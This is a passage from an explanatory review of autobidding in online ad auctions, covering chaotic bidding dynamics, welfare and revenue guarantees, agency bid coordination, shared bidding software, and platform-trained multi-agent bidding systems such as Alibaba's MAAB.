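
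These cycles disappear in first-price auctions. Paes Leme and colleagues prove that all multipliers converge to 1 in this format, so each bidder with a target of 1 bids its full value. For profit-seeking Q-learners, by contrast, first-price auctions were the format that produced low bids.

### Chaos with two bidders and two items

Anagnostides and colleagues showed that return-targeting bidders in second-price auctions can also behave chaotically. A tiny difference in starting bids then grows until the two paths no longer resemble each other, so the market lacks the predictability of one that cycles.

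For bidders that adjust continuously, the researchers built a market that imitates Chua's circuit, an electronic circuit known for its chaotic voltages. Each voltage corresponds to one autobidder's multiplier. The voltages affect themselves and one another according to fixed equations, and the researchers chose items, values and reserve prices that make the multipliers follow nearly the same equations.

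The researchers use reserve prices to reproduce the effect of a voltage on itself. If a bidder faces many items whose reserve prices are above what the items are worth to it, raising its multiplier makes it buy more of them at a loss, and its surplus falls. Placing more items at a given reserve price makes the surplus fall faster when the bids reach that price, so the researchers can choose the shape of the curve relating surplus to the multiplier.

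Effects between bidders are harder to imitate, because a bidder that raises its multiplier normally raises its rivals' costs and pushes their multipliers down, while in the circuit a rise in one voltage can also push another up. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore added a mirror bidder for each original one. If the original's multiplier is m, the mirror's multiplier m̄ changes at the rate λ·(3 − m − m̄), so a large λ keeps it close to 3 − m. When m rises, the mirror bids less, which makes items cheaper for any bidder competing with it.

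They prove that a market can match the circuit's equations as closely as desired. A close match does not guarantee similar long-run behaviour, so they also test the resulting market numerically and find that nearby paths separate exponentially, as they do in chaotic systems.

Bidders that adjust in separate steps need no such construction. Take the two-item market again, with both bidders starting from the same multiplier m. Each wins the item it values at 2 and pays the other's bid, which is m. Its surplus is 2 − m, and one common update rule gives

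new m = m · exp(η · (2 − m)),

where η is the learning rate. The behaviour depends on η:

- Below 1, a multiplier that starts near 2 settles there, and each bidder pays exactly what its item is worth.
- At about 1.10, the multiplier can alternate between 1 and 3.
- From about 1.61, it can repeat every three steps. By a theorem of Li and Yorke, a rule of this type with a three-step cycle also has cycles of every other length, as well as countless starting points from which the path never settles into any cycle.

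Biologists use the same equation, the Ricker model, to describe fish populations that overshoot their food supply and crash. The autobidder overshoots similarly because a large η makes it overcorrect for a small surplus.

This example needs a high learning rate and identical starting points, and the chaos vanishes if the software never lets its multiplier drop below 1. Average revenue is also still about 4 per round, so the seller loses nothing. In another example from the paper, a single autobidder buys items worth 1 each, with reserve prices spread evenly from zero upwards. When its bids become chaotic, average revenue falls well below the equilibrium level of 2, even though the bidder has no one to coordinate with.

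### How much value and revenue survive

Bids that never settle can still produce a reasonable allocation of ads. Researchers usually measure it by liquid welfare, the most that the advertisers would be able and willing to pay for what they receive:

W = Σ min(budget, total value received), summed over advertisers.

In the $0.40 example, each advertiser receives impressions worth $50 but can pay only $20, so W is $40.

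Gaitonde and colleagues prove that if every bidder follows their budget rule, expected liquid welfare is at least half of the highest possible level, minus an error that becomes negligible over many auctions. The guarantee holds even if the bids do not converge, and it covers first-price, second-price and generalized second-price auctions. *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (Lucier, Pattathil and colleagues, 2023) proves the same guarantee for bidders that also have return targets, in single-item auctions.

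*Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World* (Feng, Lucier and Slivkins, 2023) gives an example, scaled here to 100 impressions, in which about half of the possible value is lost. Advertiser A values each impression at $100 but has only $100 to spend, while B values each at $1 and has no budget limit. The pacing price is $1, so A buys all 100 impressions, and W is only $100 because it counts A's value only up to A's budget. Giving A one impression and B the other 99 would raise W to $199.

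Low regret does not provide this protection. Gaitonde and colleagues show that bidders with budgets can all have low regret while liquid welfare is an arbitrarily small share of the optimum. In their simulations with campaign data from Microsoft's Bing, Adam, an optimisation method common in machine learning, gave individual bidders lower regret than the budget rule but produced less liquid welfare overall.

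The guarantee covers who gets the ads, so it does not rule out low prices. When two identical Q-learners split the auctions at a quarter of the competitive price, the seller loses three-quarters of its revenue, but welfare is still at its maximum because every impression goes to an advertiser who values it fully.

*Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (Caragiannis, Ipsen and Skoulakis, 2026) proves that a first-price pacing equilibrium brings in at least half of what the seller could earn even if it charged each advertiser a different price for the same item. In one example, one buyer values an item at $10 and has $6, and another values it at $4 and has $4. With separate prices, the seller could sell 60% of the item to the first buyer for $6 and the rest to the second for $1.60, earning $7.60. The pacing equilibrium gives the whole item to the first buyer for $6, which is 79% as much.

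If campaigns start and end at different times and the platform recomputes the equilibrium each day, the guarantee drops to a quarter. Both results take advertisers' reported budgets and values as given.

### Budgets as a way to lower the price

Advertisers choose what to report, and Feng and colleagues treat that choice as a game of its own. Return to the 100 impressions worth $1 each, but now suppose that both advertisers have plenty of money and care about profit. Each tells its autobidder a budget, and the autobidders pace as before. If one advertiser reports $25 and the other reports w, the price is (w + 25)/100 as long as that is no more than $1, and the second advertiser's profit is

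100·w/(w + 25) − w.

If one advertiser reports a budget of $25, the other's profit is highest when it also reports $25, so neither can gain by changing its budget alone. The price is then $0.50, and each advertiser makes a profit of $25. If both report $100, the price is $1 and neither makes a profit, but again neither can gain by changing its budget alone. Every price between $0.50 and $1 is also an equilibrium price.

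Coordination could therefore move up to the level of budgets, but only in a limited sense. Strategic budgets can halve the price, but without threats, repetition or learning. Each advertiser buys less, as any large buyer might, because a bigger budget would raise the price of everything it buys. The bids would look the same as those of two advertisers who really had only $25.

A price below $0.50 would take something closer to coordination. If both advertisers reported budgets of $10, the price would be $0.20 and each would earn $40, but either could raise its profit to about $47 by reporting about $22 instead. To keep both budgets at $10, the advertisers would need the kind of restraint that repeated games can sustain, or a single agency that set both budgets. Feng and colleagues model a single choice of budgets, so they leave open whether advertisers who revise their budgets every week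 would learn such restraint.

More competition weakens the effect. With n identical advertisers, the lowest equilibrium price under Feng and colleagues' formula is 1 − 1/n times the value, or $0.90 for a $1 value with ten advertisers. Caragiannis and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation with real data in which advertisers had very little to gain from misreporting their values and budgets to a first-price pacing system. Large savings are therefore most plausible where only a few advertisers want the same audience.

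Feng and colleagues also find that liquid welfare is at least half of the optimum whenever the advertisers' choices form an equilibrium without randomisation. This guarantee depends on advertisers being able to set budgets. If they can set only a maximum bid or a return target, liquid welfare as a share of the optimum can shrink in proportion to the number of advertisers.

### Whether advertisers report truthfully

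Bidders who value leftover money have an incentive to report a low budget, but a marketing department that must spend its budget by the end of the quarter does not. Feng and colleagues note that for these value maximisers, truthful reporting is an equilibrium when the platform runs first-price auctions with pacing.

Second-price auctions do not have this property. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) gives an example with two advertisers whose true budgets are 20 and 40. The first does better by reporting a different budget, even though it only wants to maximize value. The auction is truthful for someone who bids directly, but the advertiser acts through an autobidder, whose multiplier also changes how the rival's autobidder bids. Kolumbus and Nisan found a similar problem with values reported to learning agents.

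Return targets can also lower prices when advertisers buy on several platforms. *Platform Competition in the Autobidding World* (Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues, 2024) considers a platform that switches from second-price to first-price auctions. Its revenue rises or stays the same at first, because the autobidders adjust their bids quickly but still have their old targets. Advertisers then notice that they are getting less value there, so they raise their return target on that platform and lower it elsewhere. If they compete closely and react strongly, the platform can end up with less revenue than before the switch. In that case, a short experiment would favour the wrong format. The later fall in revenue could also look like coordination, even though each advertiser is only moving money to where it buys more.

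### Profit-seeking bidders limited to one multiplier

Pacing can also produce low bids without budgets or targets. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kokkalis and Latifian, 2026) studies bidders who want profit but must use one multiplier across many simultaneous first-price auctions. Suppose a bidder values two items at $10 and $4, and its rival bids $3 for each. A multiplier just above 0.30 wins the first item for about $3, a profit of $7. To win the second item as well, the bidder needs a multiplier above 0.75, which raises its payment for the first item to $7.50 and cuts its total profit to $3.50. The bidder therefore earns more by bidding about $1.20 for the second item and losing it, although it could win that item for little more than $3 if it could set each bid separately.

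Because each bidder's best multiplier can jump when a rival changes its own, there may be no stable outcome. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues found markets with only two bidders and two items that have no equilibrium without randomisation. They also prove that deciding whether a larger market has one is NP-complete, so there is probably no efficient general method. When an equilibrium does exist, its total value is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible. In markets without one, analysts lack the usual benchmark for measuring bid suppression, which is a set of multipliers where each bidder's choice is its best reply to the others.

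## One agent bidding for several rivals

An agency that bids for two competing advertisers can lower the price they pay without threats or learning. Suppose an impression is worth $10 to one client and $8 to the other, and the best outside bid is $3. If the clients bid separately in a second-price auction, the first wins and pays $8. If the agency holds back the second client's bid, the first pays only $3. The seller receives $5 less, and the second client loses nothing because it would not have won.

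The second client also has no reason to leave the agency. If it bid for itself, it would have to pay $10 to beat the first client's bid for something worth $8. In a first-price auction, the agency would have to lower the winning bid to just above $3, and the second client could then leave and win with $3.50. A common agent can therefore exploit second-price auctions more easily, whereas separate Q-learners made low bids in first-price auctions.

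### What an agency can do when there are several slots

Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta (2020), in *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions*, model a search auction in which an agency chooses its clients' bids to maximise their total profit but can't move money between them. The other advertisers, called independents, bid for themselves. All bidders know one another's values.

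In the earlier auction, five advertisers value a click at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, and four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. Without an agency, the seller earns $96 under either the VCG rule or the generalized second-price rule. Now suppose one agency bids for the $5 and $3 advertisers.

Under the VCG rule, the agency lowers the $3 client's bid to just above $2, which still wins the third slot. If the top advertiser were absent, the $3 client would move up a slot and get five more clicks. The top advertiser pays the $3 client's bid for each of those clicks, so they now cost it $10 instead of $15. The independent in the second slot saves $5 for the same reason, and the seller's revenue falls to $86.

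In a generalized second-price auction, the $3 client's bid sets the price of the second slot, which belongs to an independent. Lowering that bid helps the agency only because the independent then lowers its own. In the model, an independent bids the amount b at which it would be equally happy to keep its slot or to move up one slot and pay b per click:

b = v − (x/x′) · (v − p).

Here v is the advertiser's value per click, p is the price it pays now, and x and x′ are the clicks in its own slot and in the slot above. When the agency cuts the $3 client's bid from $2.30 to $1.60, the $4 advertiser's bid drops from 4 − ½ · (4 − 2.30) = $3.15 to 4 − ½ · (4 − 1.60) = $2.80. The agency's client in the top slot pays that bid for each of its 20 clicks, so it saves $7. The $4 advertiser also saves $7, and revenue falls to $82.

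An agency that wants to avoid suspicion can bid for the $3 client as if a click were worth only $2 to that client. The client then bids $1.80, the $4 advertiser bids $2.90 and revenue is $86, the same as under the VCG rule. Someone who sees the bids in a single auction but doesn't know the client's value can't tell this apart from competition.

The VCG auction is less vulnerable to an agency's coordinated bidding than the generalized second-price auction, because independent advertisers keep bidding their true values whatever the agency does. Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta prove that the generalized second-price auction never earns more than the VCG auction with the same agency, provided the agency keeps the advertisers in order of value. This is surprising because economists usually consider the VCG auction highly vulnerable to collusion.

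### What limits the agency

A client will leave the agency if it can earn more by bidding for itself. The model assumes that the client correctly predicts how the agency would then bid for its remaining clients. In one VCG example, the agency could raise its clients' total profit from 650 to 655 by moving one of them from the second slot to the third. That client would then earn 145, but it could earn 150 by bidding for itself, so the agency leaves it in the second slot.

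This constraint ensures that slots always go to advertisers in order of value in the model's VCG auctions, but not in generalized second-price auctions. In an example with eight advertisers, the agency cuts one client's bid so far that the slot just above that client becomes a bargain. An independent advertiser moves down to take that slot, which lets the agency's other client move above the independent, even though the independent values a click more.

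The revenue loss depends on which advertisers share the agency. If two clients are next to each other in the ranking, the agency can lower the higher one's bid further without losing that slot, because it also controls the bid just below. Clients near the bottom also matter, because a low bid affects the prices of all the slots above it. If one agency handled everyone except the $3 advertiser in the example, revenue would fall to $60, even with disguised bids.

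Dividing the same clients between two agencies would recover only part of the loss and could make the auction unstable. Suppose one agency has the $5 and $2 advertisers and the other has the $4 and $1 advertisers. The second agency would like its $1 client to bid nothing. The first agency could then lower its $2 client's bid to almost nothing, but that would let the $1 client take the better slot very cheaply. No set of bids satisfies both agencies, so their bids are likely to cycle.

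The largest losses in the model depend on how independent advertisers react. In the five-advertiser example, the agency's entire $7 gain in the generalized second-price auction came from the $4 advertiser's software lowering its bid from $3.15.

### Agency mergers and Google's search revenue

*From Mad Men to Maths Men* (Decarolis and Rovigatti, 2019) estimates how agency concentration affects Google's search ad revenue. It links about 6,000 of the largest American online advertisers to their agencies and to the keywords they bid on, using data on nearly 40 million Google keyword auctions. Agencies or other intermediaries were involved in about 75% of the slots sold. Most large agencies belonged to one of seven networks, and the four largest networks accounted for about 70% of search volume between 2014 and 2017.

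To define markets, the researchers used language-processing software to group keywords with similar meanings. They then divided each group by which advertisers bid on the keywords. The main analysis covered about 26,000 markets, with an average of 37 keywords and four advertisers each.

They measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares in percent. Four agencies with 25% of a market's clicks each give an index of 2,500, and a single agency with all the clicks gives 10,000. The average index was 2,740.

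Simply comparing concentrated markets with others could be misleading. If a product becomes fashionable, for example, many advertisers may hire the agency that specialises in it, which would raise concentration and revenue. Decarolis and Rovigatti therefore used changes in concentration caused by 21 acquisitions and two divestments. When a network with 20% of a market buys an agency with 10%, that market's index rises by 30² − 20² − 10² = 400 points. The index doesn't change in markets where only one of them has clients. Networks often buy an agency for reasons such as its founder's retirement, so the price of a particular keyword is unlikely to have caused the purchase.

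The estimates imply that an increase of 245 points, the average in markets affected by a merger, reduced Google's revenue by 11.3%. If each merger counts equally, the average increase is 120 points and the reduction is 5.5%. The price per click fell, while the number of searches and the number of keywords showed no statistically significant change.

A network can keep its clients from competing without adjusting bids inside an auction. Google lets advertisers target ads by postcode and by 15-minute period, so a network can rotate two clients so that they reach the same audience but never enter the same auction. It can also keep clients from bidding on each other's brand names. After mergers, advertisers bid less often on rivals' brands. Some of Banchio and Mantegazza's Q-learners learned to do the same without a common agent.

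There are several reasons to treat the 11.3% figure with caution:

- Decarolis and Rovigatti did not observe Google's revenue. They calculated it from yearly average prices, search volumes and click rates supplied by outside data firms.
- The result depends on how they define a market. When they treated each advertiser industry as one market, the estimated effect changed sign and became implausibly large. They argue that whole industries are too broad to show which advertisers compete.
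- Lower prices may have causes other than coordinated bids. A larger agency can pool data to improve its clients' quality scores, which reduces what they pay per click. Industry experts also told the researchers that networks may negotiate side deals with Google.
- The estimate leaves out Google's response. Google has raised reserve prices, shown fewer ads and promoted its own bidding tools. In the American Economic Association's summary of the study, Decarolis warned that tools of this kind could help platforms keep their monopoly power.

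Agency networks have also become more concentrated since the study. Omnicom has merged with IPG, creating what The Current, a trade publication, calls the world's largest advertising holding company by revenue. In 2017 the two had 14% and 19% of the search volume in Decarolis and Rovigatti's data. With those shares, the merger would add 532 points to a concentration index for the whole market, though the effect in each keyword market would depend on how often the two companies' clients compete.

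### Evidence from individual bids

In *Bid Coordination in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Decarolis, Goldmanis and colleagues (2023) used actual bids from a major search engine they could not name. The bids covered 71 popular keywords around the end of 2010. For each keyword, exactly one agency was bidding for two advertisers.

The researchers compared repeated auctions for the same keyword and detected coordination in 55% of cases. Most of these matched the disguised strategy, in which the agency bids as if a client had a lower value. The low bids concealed the clients' true values, so the researchers could estimate only an upper limit on the lost revenue. That limit ranged from 5.3% to 10.4% of competitive revenue.

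About three-quarters of the loss came from independents lowering their bids. But the researchers calculated this share using the bidding rule in the 2020 model, so it does not separately confirm that independents react as the model predicts.

The data are old, but rivals still often shared an agency in 2017. That year, according to the same paper, 41% of popular Google keywords with an ad from an intermediary had ads from at least two clients of the same agency or network. No keyword had two competing agencies with several clients each, so the 2017 data can't be used to test the predicted cycles between agencies.

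### Clients with return targets

The agency model assumes that clients want profit, but many autobidders maximise value subject to a return target and may bid more than an impression is worth. *On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, studies coordination among such bidders.

In the model, a group of N members takes part in T second-price auctions. Each member needs at least $1 of value per dollar spent. In every auction, the members draw their values independently from the same distribution, and the highest outside bid, d, comes from another distribution. Under coordination, the member with the highest value bids and the others bid zero.

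Whether this helps every member depends on the two highest values in the group, v₁ and v₂:

Δ = E[(v₂ − d)⁺ − (d − v₁)⁺] ≥ 0.

E is the average over many auctions, and the plus signs mean negative amounts count as zero. The first term is the saving from holding back the second-highest member's bid, which lowers the price from v₂ to d when v₂ is higher than d. The second term allows for overbidding. If the outside bid is higher than every member's value, an autobidder that bids above value may still win the auction, at a loss of d − v₁.

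Guan and colleagues prove that if the condition holds, coordination raises each member's expected surplus by at least TΔ/N under any algorithm that never bids below value. If Δ is negative, coordination makes every member worse off under at least one such algorithm.

With four members whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and an outside bid with the same distribution, the first term averages 1/5 and the second 1/30, so Δ is 1/6. Over 4,000 auctions, each member gains at least 4,000 × (1/6)/4, or about 167. With only two members, the two terms are equal, so Δ is zero. A large enough group always satisfies the condition.

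In a simulation of the four-member case, the group's surplus per auction rose from −0.077 to 0.302. The members had been driving up one another's prices and missing their return targets, and coordination corrected this. Their total value also rose, from 0.774 to 0.800.

The researchers also prove a result for mirror-descent algorithms, a common type that bids more after a surplus and less after a loss. Coordinating these algorithms gives the group at least as much total value in the long run as independent bidding, whatever the sign of Δ. If Δ is at least zero, no other way of coordinating the group's bids can produce more value.

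In that case, the highest-value member eventually bids enough to beat any outside bid. Outside advertisers can therefore lose impressions to the group, whereas in the agency model some independent advertisers save money. The proof assumes that outside advertisers don't change their bids in response, which becomes less plausible when one group starts winning nearly every impression.

Guan and colleagues also tested coordination with auction data from iPinYou, a Chinese advertising platform:

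| Members | Value per auction, independent | Value per auction, coordinated | Surplus, independent | Surplus, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.928 | −0.040 | 0.155 |
| 5 | 0.608 | 0.958 | −0.065 | 0.172 |

These gains are large, but they come from a simulation. The dataset contains 2.5 million winning prices and no record of which bidders coordinated. The researchers pooled the prices, rescaled them to lie between 0 and 1, and drew each member's value at random from the pool. They drew outside bids from the same pool and multiplied them by a random number between 1 and 2. The test uses a realistic spread of prices, but it can't show how real rivals' values are correlated or how outsiders would respond.

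If members' values come from different distributions, the condition on Δ guarantees a higher surplus only for the group as a whole. Some members may do worse, and the agency might have to compensate them so that they stay.

### Which arrangements are tacit

When an agency lowers one client's bid to help another, the coordination is deliberate rather than tacit, because one firm chooses both bids. The clients may never communicate or even know that they share an agency. The agency needs only software that maximises their joint profit, not an agreement between them, and this complicates the legal treatment of agreements.

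A single advertiser may also run many campaigns. Guan and colleagues cite Amazon, Temu and Shein as companies with large numbers of ads. A retailer that stops two of its own ads from bidding against each other is managing its own spending, not coordinating with rivals. But the seller can lose as much revenue as it would if an agency coordinated bids for several rivals, so we can't tell from low bids alone which arrangement caused them.

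Rivals that buy the same bidding software are harder to classify. If each copy pursues only its own customer's goal, the copies may bid alike because they respond to the same information in the same way. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) discusses such correlated decisions as "algorithmic monoculture". Similar bids are not necessarily low, though. The coordination is tacit if separate copies learn to keep each other's bids low, as the identical Q-learners did. If the software takes other customers' profits into account, the supplier acts as a common agent.

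Evidence from petrol stations fits more than one of these explanations. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey, reports that margins in German markets with two stations rose by 28% after both adopted pricing software. Prices did not change in markets with only one station. This suggests that the software affected competition, but it does not show whether a common supplier was responsible.

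*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) examined the software supplier's role more directly, using Australian electricity auctions in which large batteries sell stored power. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, managed two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier was known. Bids from batteries with the same software tended to change together, but this could be a common response to scarce power.

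Eschenbaum estimated the value of each battery's stored energy, then recalculated market prices as if the battery had offered more power at a lower price. During the evening peak, batteries passed up profitable sales when those sales would have reduced the profits of other firms' batteries using the same software. Their bids were set as if those rivals' profits counted almost as much as their own.

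This happened only where one supplier managed more than about 30% of the battery capacity close to setting the price. Eschenbaum also compared the real groups with 500 made-up groups of batteries that used different software, and none explained the bids as well. He estimates the cost to consumers at $5.5 million a year.

The result shows that a shared supplier can matter even when customers own their assets separately. It does not establish whether the suppliers designed the software to protect other customers or the behaviour arose some other way. It also concerns sellers, who gain from higher prices, and a market where researchers can estimate the value of what each firm sells. Repeating the test in ad auctions would require estimates of what each impression is worth to each advertiser.

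### The case for joint management

Sharing an agent can have benefits that don't depend on weaker competition. In the opening example, the impression still goes to the client that values it most, so the lower price only moves money from the seller to the advertiser. An agency can also keep poorly informed clients from overbidding, manage their budgets better and bring new advertisers into the auctions. In Decarolis and Rovigatti's data, advertisers that joined an agency went from about 250 keywords to nearly 500, while their average price fell from about $4 a click to $3. Some of that drop may reflect better bidding by firms that had been overpaying.

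Large agencies may also offset the power of a dominant seller. Decarolis and Rovigatti cite figures showing that Google earned 75% to 80% of American search advertising revenue in 2016–18. If agencies obtain lower prices and pass the savings on, advertisers' costs fall and consumers may eventually pay less. But the agencies may keep some of the savings. Decarolis and Rovigatti cite fees of around 17% of ad spending, based on display advertising.

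Coordination could benefit the seller. Fu and Lin (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate Bidders in Non-Truthful Auctions*, propose a mediator that recommends strategies no bidder would gain by abandoning. The mediator could prevent the unstable bidding that independent software sometimes produces in first-price auctions. It can also choose from a wider set of stable outcomes than independent bidders can reach, and some of these may bring the seller more revenue.

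Fu and Lin prove that the mediator could learn such recommendations from a moderate number of samples of bidders' values. For n bidders and an allowed error of ε, that number grows roughly in proportion to n/ε². The wider set can also contain outcomes that are worse for the seller, and an agency paid by advertisers has little reason to avoid them.

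## Bidding agents trained together by the platform

A platform that supplies most of its advertisers' autobidders is a common agent too, but unlike an agency it collects what the advertisers pay. It has to decide what each autobidder should learn to maximise. If each autobidder maximises only its own advertiser's results, the autobidders may drive up one another's costs, and advertisers with large budgets may win impressions that others value more. If they all maximise the advertisers' combined results, they have little reason to bid against each other, and the platform may lose much of its revenue.

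In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sponsored Search Real-time Bidding*, Zhao, Qiu and colleagues at Alibaba (2018) tested learning agents that adjusted a bid multiplier every hour in live search auctions. For ten ads with no keywords in common, the agents brought in 35% more sales per unit of advertising cost than the existing method. For 1,000 competing ads, the gain was only 6.3% when the agents were trained separately, and 13.0% when each agent's reward also included the combined sales of all the ads. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that the separately trained agents had bid up one another's costs. The evidence for this is thin, because the larger test lasted one day and those agents still paid 3.4% less per click than the existing method.

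Rewarding agents for combined results can also hurt individual advertisers. *Real-Time Bidding with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Display Advertising* (Jin, Song and colleagues, 2018) simulated three groups of merchants on Alibaba's shopping site Taobao. A shared reward raised total sales from 18,199 to 19,501 yuan, but one group's sales fell from 4,763 to 698. The platform lost almost no revenue because the merchants had tight budgets and spent over 99% of them either way, and low bids reduce a platform's revenue only when advertisers have money left over.

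### How a shared reward lowers bids

In their 2022 paper on Alibaba's MAAB system, Wen and colleagues had two Q-learning agents compete in a series of second-price auctions. Each agent had a budget but no return target. The agents had either individual rewards, where each received the value of the impressions it won, or a shared reward, where each received the total value the pair won. The table gives the results for three ways of dividing an ample budget.

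| | Individual rewards | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Total value to advertisers | 57, 56, 58 | 64, 64, 64 |
| Platform revenue | 69, 85, 71 | 28, 26, 30 |

Suppose an impression is worth $10 to advertiser A and $6 to advertiser B. Under individual rewards, B's agent earns $6 if it wins and nothing if it loses, so it tries to outbid A. Under a shared reward, B's agent earns $10 if A wins and only $6 if B wins, so it does best to lose. Bidding very low also saves A's budget for later auctions. Impressions therefore go to the advertiser who values them more, at a price far below what competition would produce.

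The agents learned on their own that low bids helped, but they cooperated because of the reward the designers chose. In Banchio and Skrzypacz's simulations, by contrast, Q-learners settled on low bids even though each was rewarded only for its own profit.

Revenue under individual rewards is not a neutral benchmark either, because these agents maximise value and, when their budgets are large, may bid more than a profit-seeking advertiser would. Part of the gap between the two columns could therefore come from overbidding under individual rewards.

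The experiment gives weaker support to the worry about rich bidders. When each agent was rewarded individually, an agent with 70% of the money won between 63% and 72% of the value, depending on the total budget. That is roughly in line with its share of the money, though Wen and colleagues call it domination. The lower total value is stronger evidence, since some impressions went to an advertiser who valued them less.

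### MAAB's split reward and minimum-bid agents

MAAB mixes the two kinds of reward. After each auction, it divides the total value won among the agents according to their bids:

reward of agent i = total value · exp(b_i/τ) / Σ exp(b_j/τ).

The sum covers all the agents, and τ controls how evenly they share the reward. Suppose A wins with a bid of 3 against B's bid of 1. With τ = 4, the value used in the main experiments, A gets 62% of the reward and B gets 38%. With τ = 0.5, A gets 98%. As τ approaches zero, the winner takes everything, as under individual rewards. As τ grows, the shares approach equality, which has the same effect as a shared reward.

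B's share rises with its bid even when it loses, so B has a reason to bid close to A without overtaking it, which supports the price. Whether B prefers to lose depends on the two values. By losing narrowly, it can get up to half of A's value. By winning, it can get at most 78% of its own value when τ is 4 and bids range from 0 to 5. In this simplified comparison, B gives way if the impression is worth less than about 64% as much to B as to A. (The theorem in the paper prints the threshold for τ upside down. This figure follows from the proof.)

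To raise revenue further, Wen and colleagues trained each autobidder against an opponent they call a bar agent. The bar agent receives the same information as the autobidder and sets a minimum bid for it. If the autobidder bids 2.0 and the minimum is 1.8, the autobidder keeps its reward and the bar agent is rewarded with the price paid in the auction. If the minimum is 2.2, neither gets a reward. The autobidder therefore learns to bid above the minimum, while the bar agent learns to raise the minimum without exceeding what the autobidder will bid.

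The bar agents take no part in live auctions. The autobidders have already learned to bid higher by then, so the platform doesn't need to announce a reserve price or change the auction's rules.

Training a separate agent for each of millions of advertisers would be impractical, and most agents would win too few auctions to learn much. MAAB therefore sorts advertisers into three groups by goal, such as clicks or purchases, and trains one policy per group. In the offline version, the policy chooses an average bid for the group, and each advertiser scales that bid by the impression's value to that advertiser relative to the group's average. If the average bid is 2 and the impression is worth 50% more than average to an advertiser, that advertiser bids 3. With this grouping, the system does not learn how advertisers in the same group affect each other.

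### Offline and live results

Wen and colleagues first tested MAAB on a sample from six hours of Alibaba search auctions, in which nearly 400 ads competed for each impression.

| Training | Value, equal budgets | Revenue, equal budgets | Value, unequal budgets | Revenue, unequal budgets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | 104.1 | 86.8 | 99.6 | 85.0 |
| Shared reward | 104.3 | 66.9 | 103.0 | 52.9 |
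| MAAB | 105.3 | 80.6 | 103.4 | 69.0 |

MAAB recovered about two-thirds of the revenue lost under the shared reward when budgets were equal, and half when they were unequal. With equal budgets, the differences in value were too small to distinguish from the variation between the three runs.

A further test, with larger budgets, isolated the effect of the minimum bids:

| Minimum bid in training | Total value | Platform revenue |
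|---|---|---|
| None | 104.0 | 99.6 |
| Fixed at 1 | 104.5 | 114.3 |
| Set by bar agents | 103.9 | 134.6 |
| Fixed at 4 | 99.3 | 164.9 |

The bar agents raised revenue by 35% with almost no loss of total value. The high fixed minimum raised revenue by 66% and cut total value by only 4.5%. A platform that cared mainly about revenue would be tempted to use the fixed minimum.

In a five-day live test on 1% of the traffic in Taobao's display advertising, MAAB raised total value by 4.6% and lowered revenue by 3.9% compared with individually rewarded agents. Advertisers in all three groups gained. Alibaba did not run a live version without bar agents, so the test can't show how much revenue those agents saved.

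Mou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints*, found a similar trade-off when they simulated 1,000 agents. MAAB produced 3.3% more value and 5.4% less revenue than separately trained agents. Their own method requires each agent to play its best reply, which in their model means spending its whole budget or reaching the highest multiplier allowed. It then searches these outcomes for the one with the most total value. In an example with three advertisers, all three spend their whole budgets in each of two equilibria, but one equilibrium gives them 5% more value.

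Agents can do little to suppress bids under this condition, because an agent with money left over has to bid more. In one version, value was 5.5% higher than with separate training and revenue was about 3% higher, although the revenue difference is within the variation between runs. But the condition makes an agent spend its budget even when prices are poor, because the advertisers in the model have no return targets.

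### A revenue constraint on Taobao

In *Multi-Agent Cooperative Bidding Games for Multi-Objective Optimization in e-Commercial Sponsored Search*, Guan, Wu and colleagues (2021) make the platform's revenue a constraint in training. Their agents cooperate to raise total sales while keeping advertisers' payments at or above a set share of those sales. The researchers note that advertisers who bid for themselves help keep prices up, but that this effect weakens as more of them switch to the platform's software.

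Each bid is a weighted average of one that serves the advertiser's own goal and one that favours ads with high expected sales. To train the system, the researchers simulated a day's auctions with thousands of versions of the bidding software, kept the best and varied them slightly for the next round. They scored each version on the advertisers' goals and on a global measure:

global score = (sales ratio − 1) − |payment ratio − 1|.

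Both ratios compare the new system with the existing one. If sales rise by 8%, the score is 0.05 whether payments fall or rise by 3%. The constraint in the formal problem, by contrast, sets only a lower limit on revenue. The two-sided penalty protects advertisers as well as the platform, whereas MAAB's bar agents always earn more when prices are higher. But it penalizes any change from the old system's revenue, so it would preserve prices that were already too high or too low.

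In a 15-day live test, with 20% of traffic on each system, the global score improved by 4.42% on average. The score combines sales and payments, so this figure does not separately measure the change in revenue. Guan, Wu and colleagues also did not test whether bids would fall without the penalty.

### PlatformBid's price floors

*PlatformBid* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that the video platform Kuaishou helped develop for comparing bidding methods from a platform's point of view. It simulates 48 advertisers in three situations: all use the same software, half use one kind and half use another, or seven have their budgets doubled for a sales event. The simulator includes a price floor to stop the agents from jointly lowering their bids. The floor is 80% of the lowest winning cost in the original data. If that cost was $1, a winning bid below $0.80 leaves the impression unsold.

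In the benchmark, Yang and colleagues assume that bids would fall without a floor. They report no run without one, so they don't measure how far bids would have fallen. They also don't report revenue directly in the simulations. The nearest measure is the share of budget spent, averaged across advertisers, which gives small and large advertisers equal weight.

Their evidence for joint suppression comes from the test with two kinds of software and few conversions (sales or sign-ups). A method based on the Decision Transformer, a neural network that predicts bids from past sequences, beat the researchers' own method, BidFlow, and paid only 63% of its target cost per conversion. Yang and colleagues infer that it had settled into low prices with its rivals, which used a closely related method. But BCQ, a form of Q-learning with a different design, also paid 63% of its target in the same test.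 Low costs could equally come from cautious bidding or picking cheap impressions.

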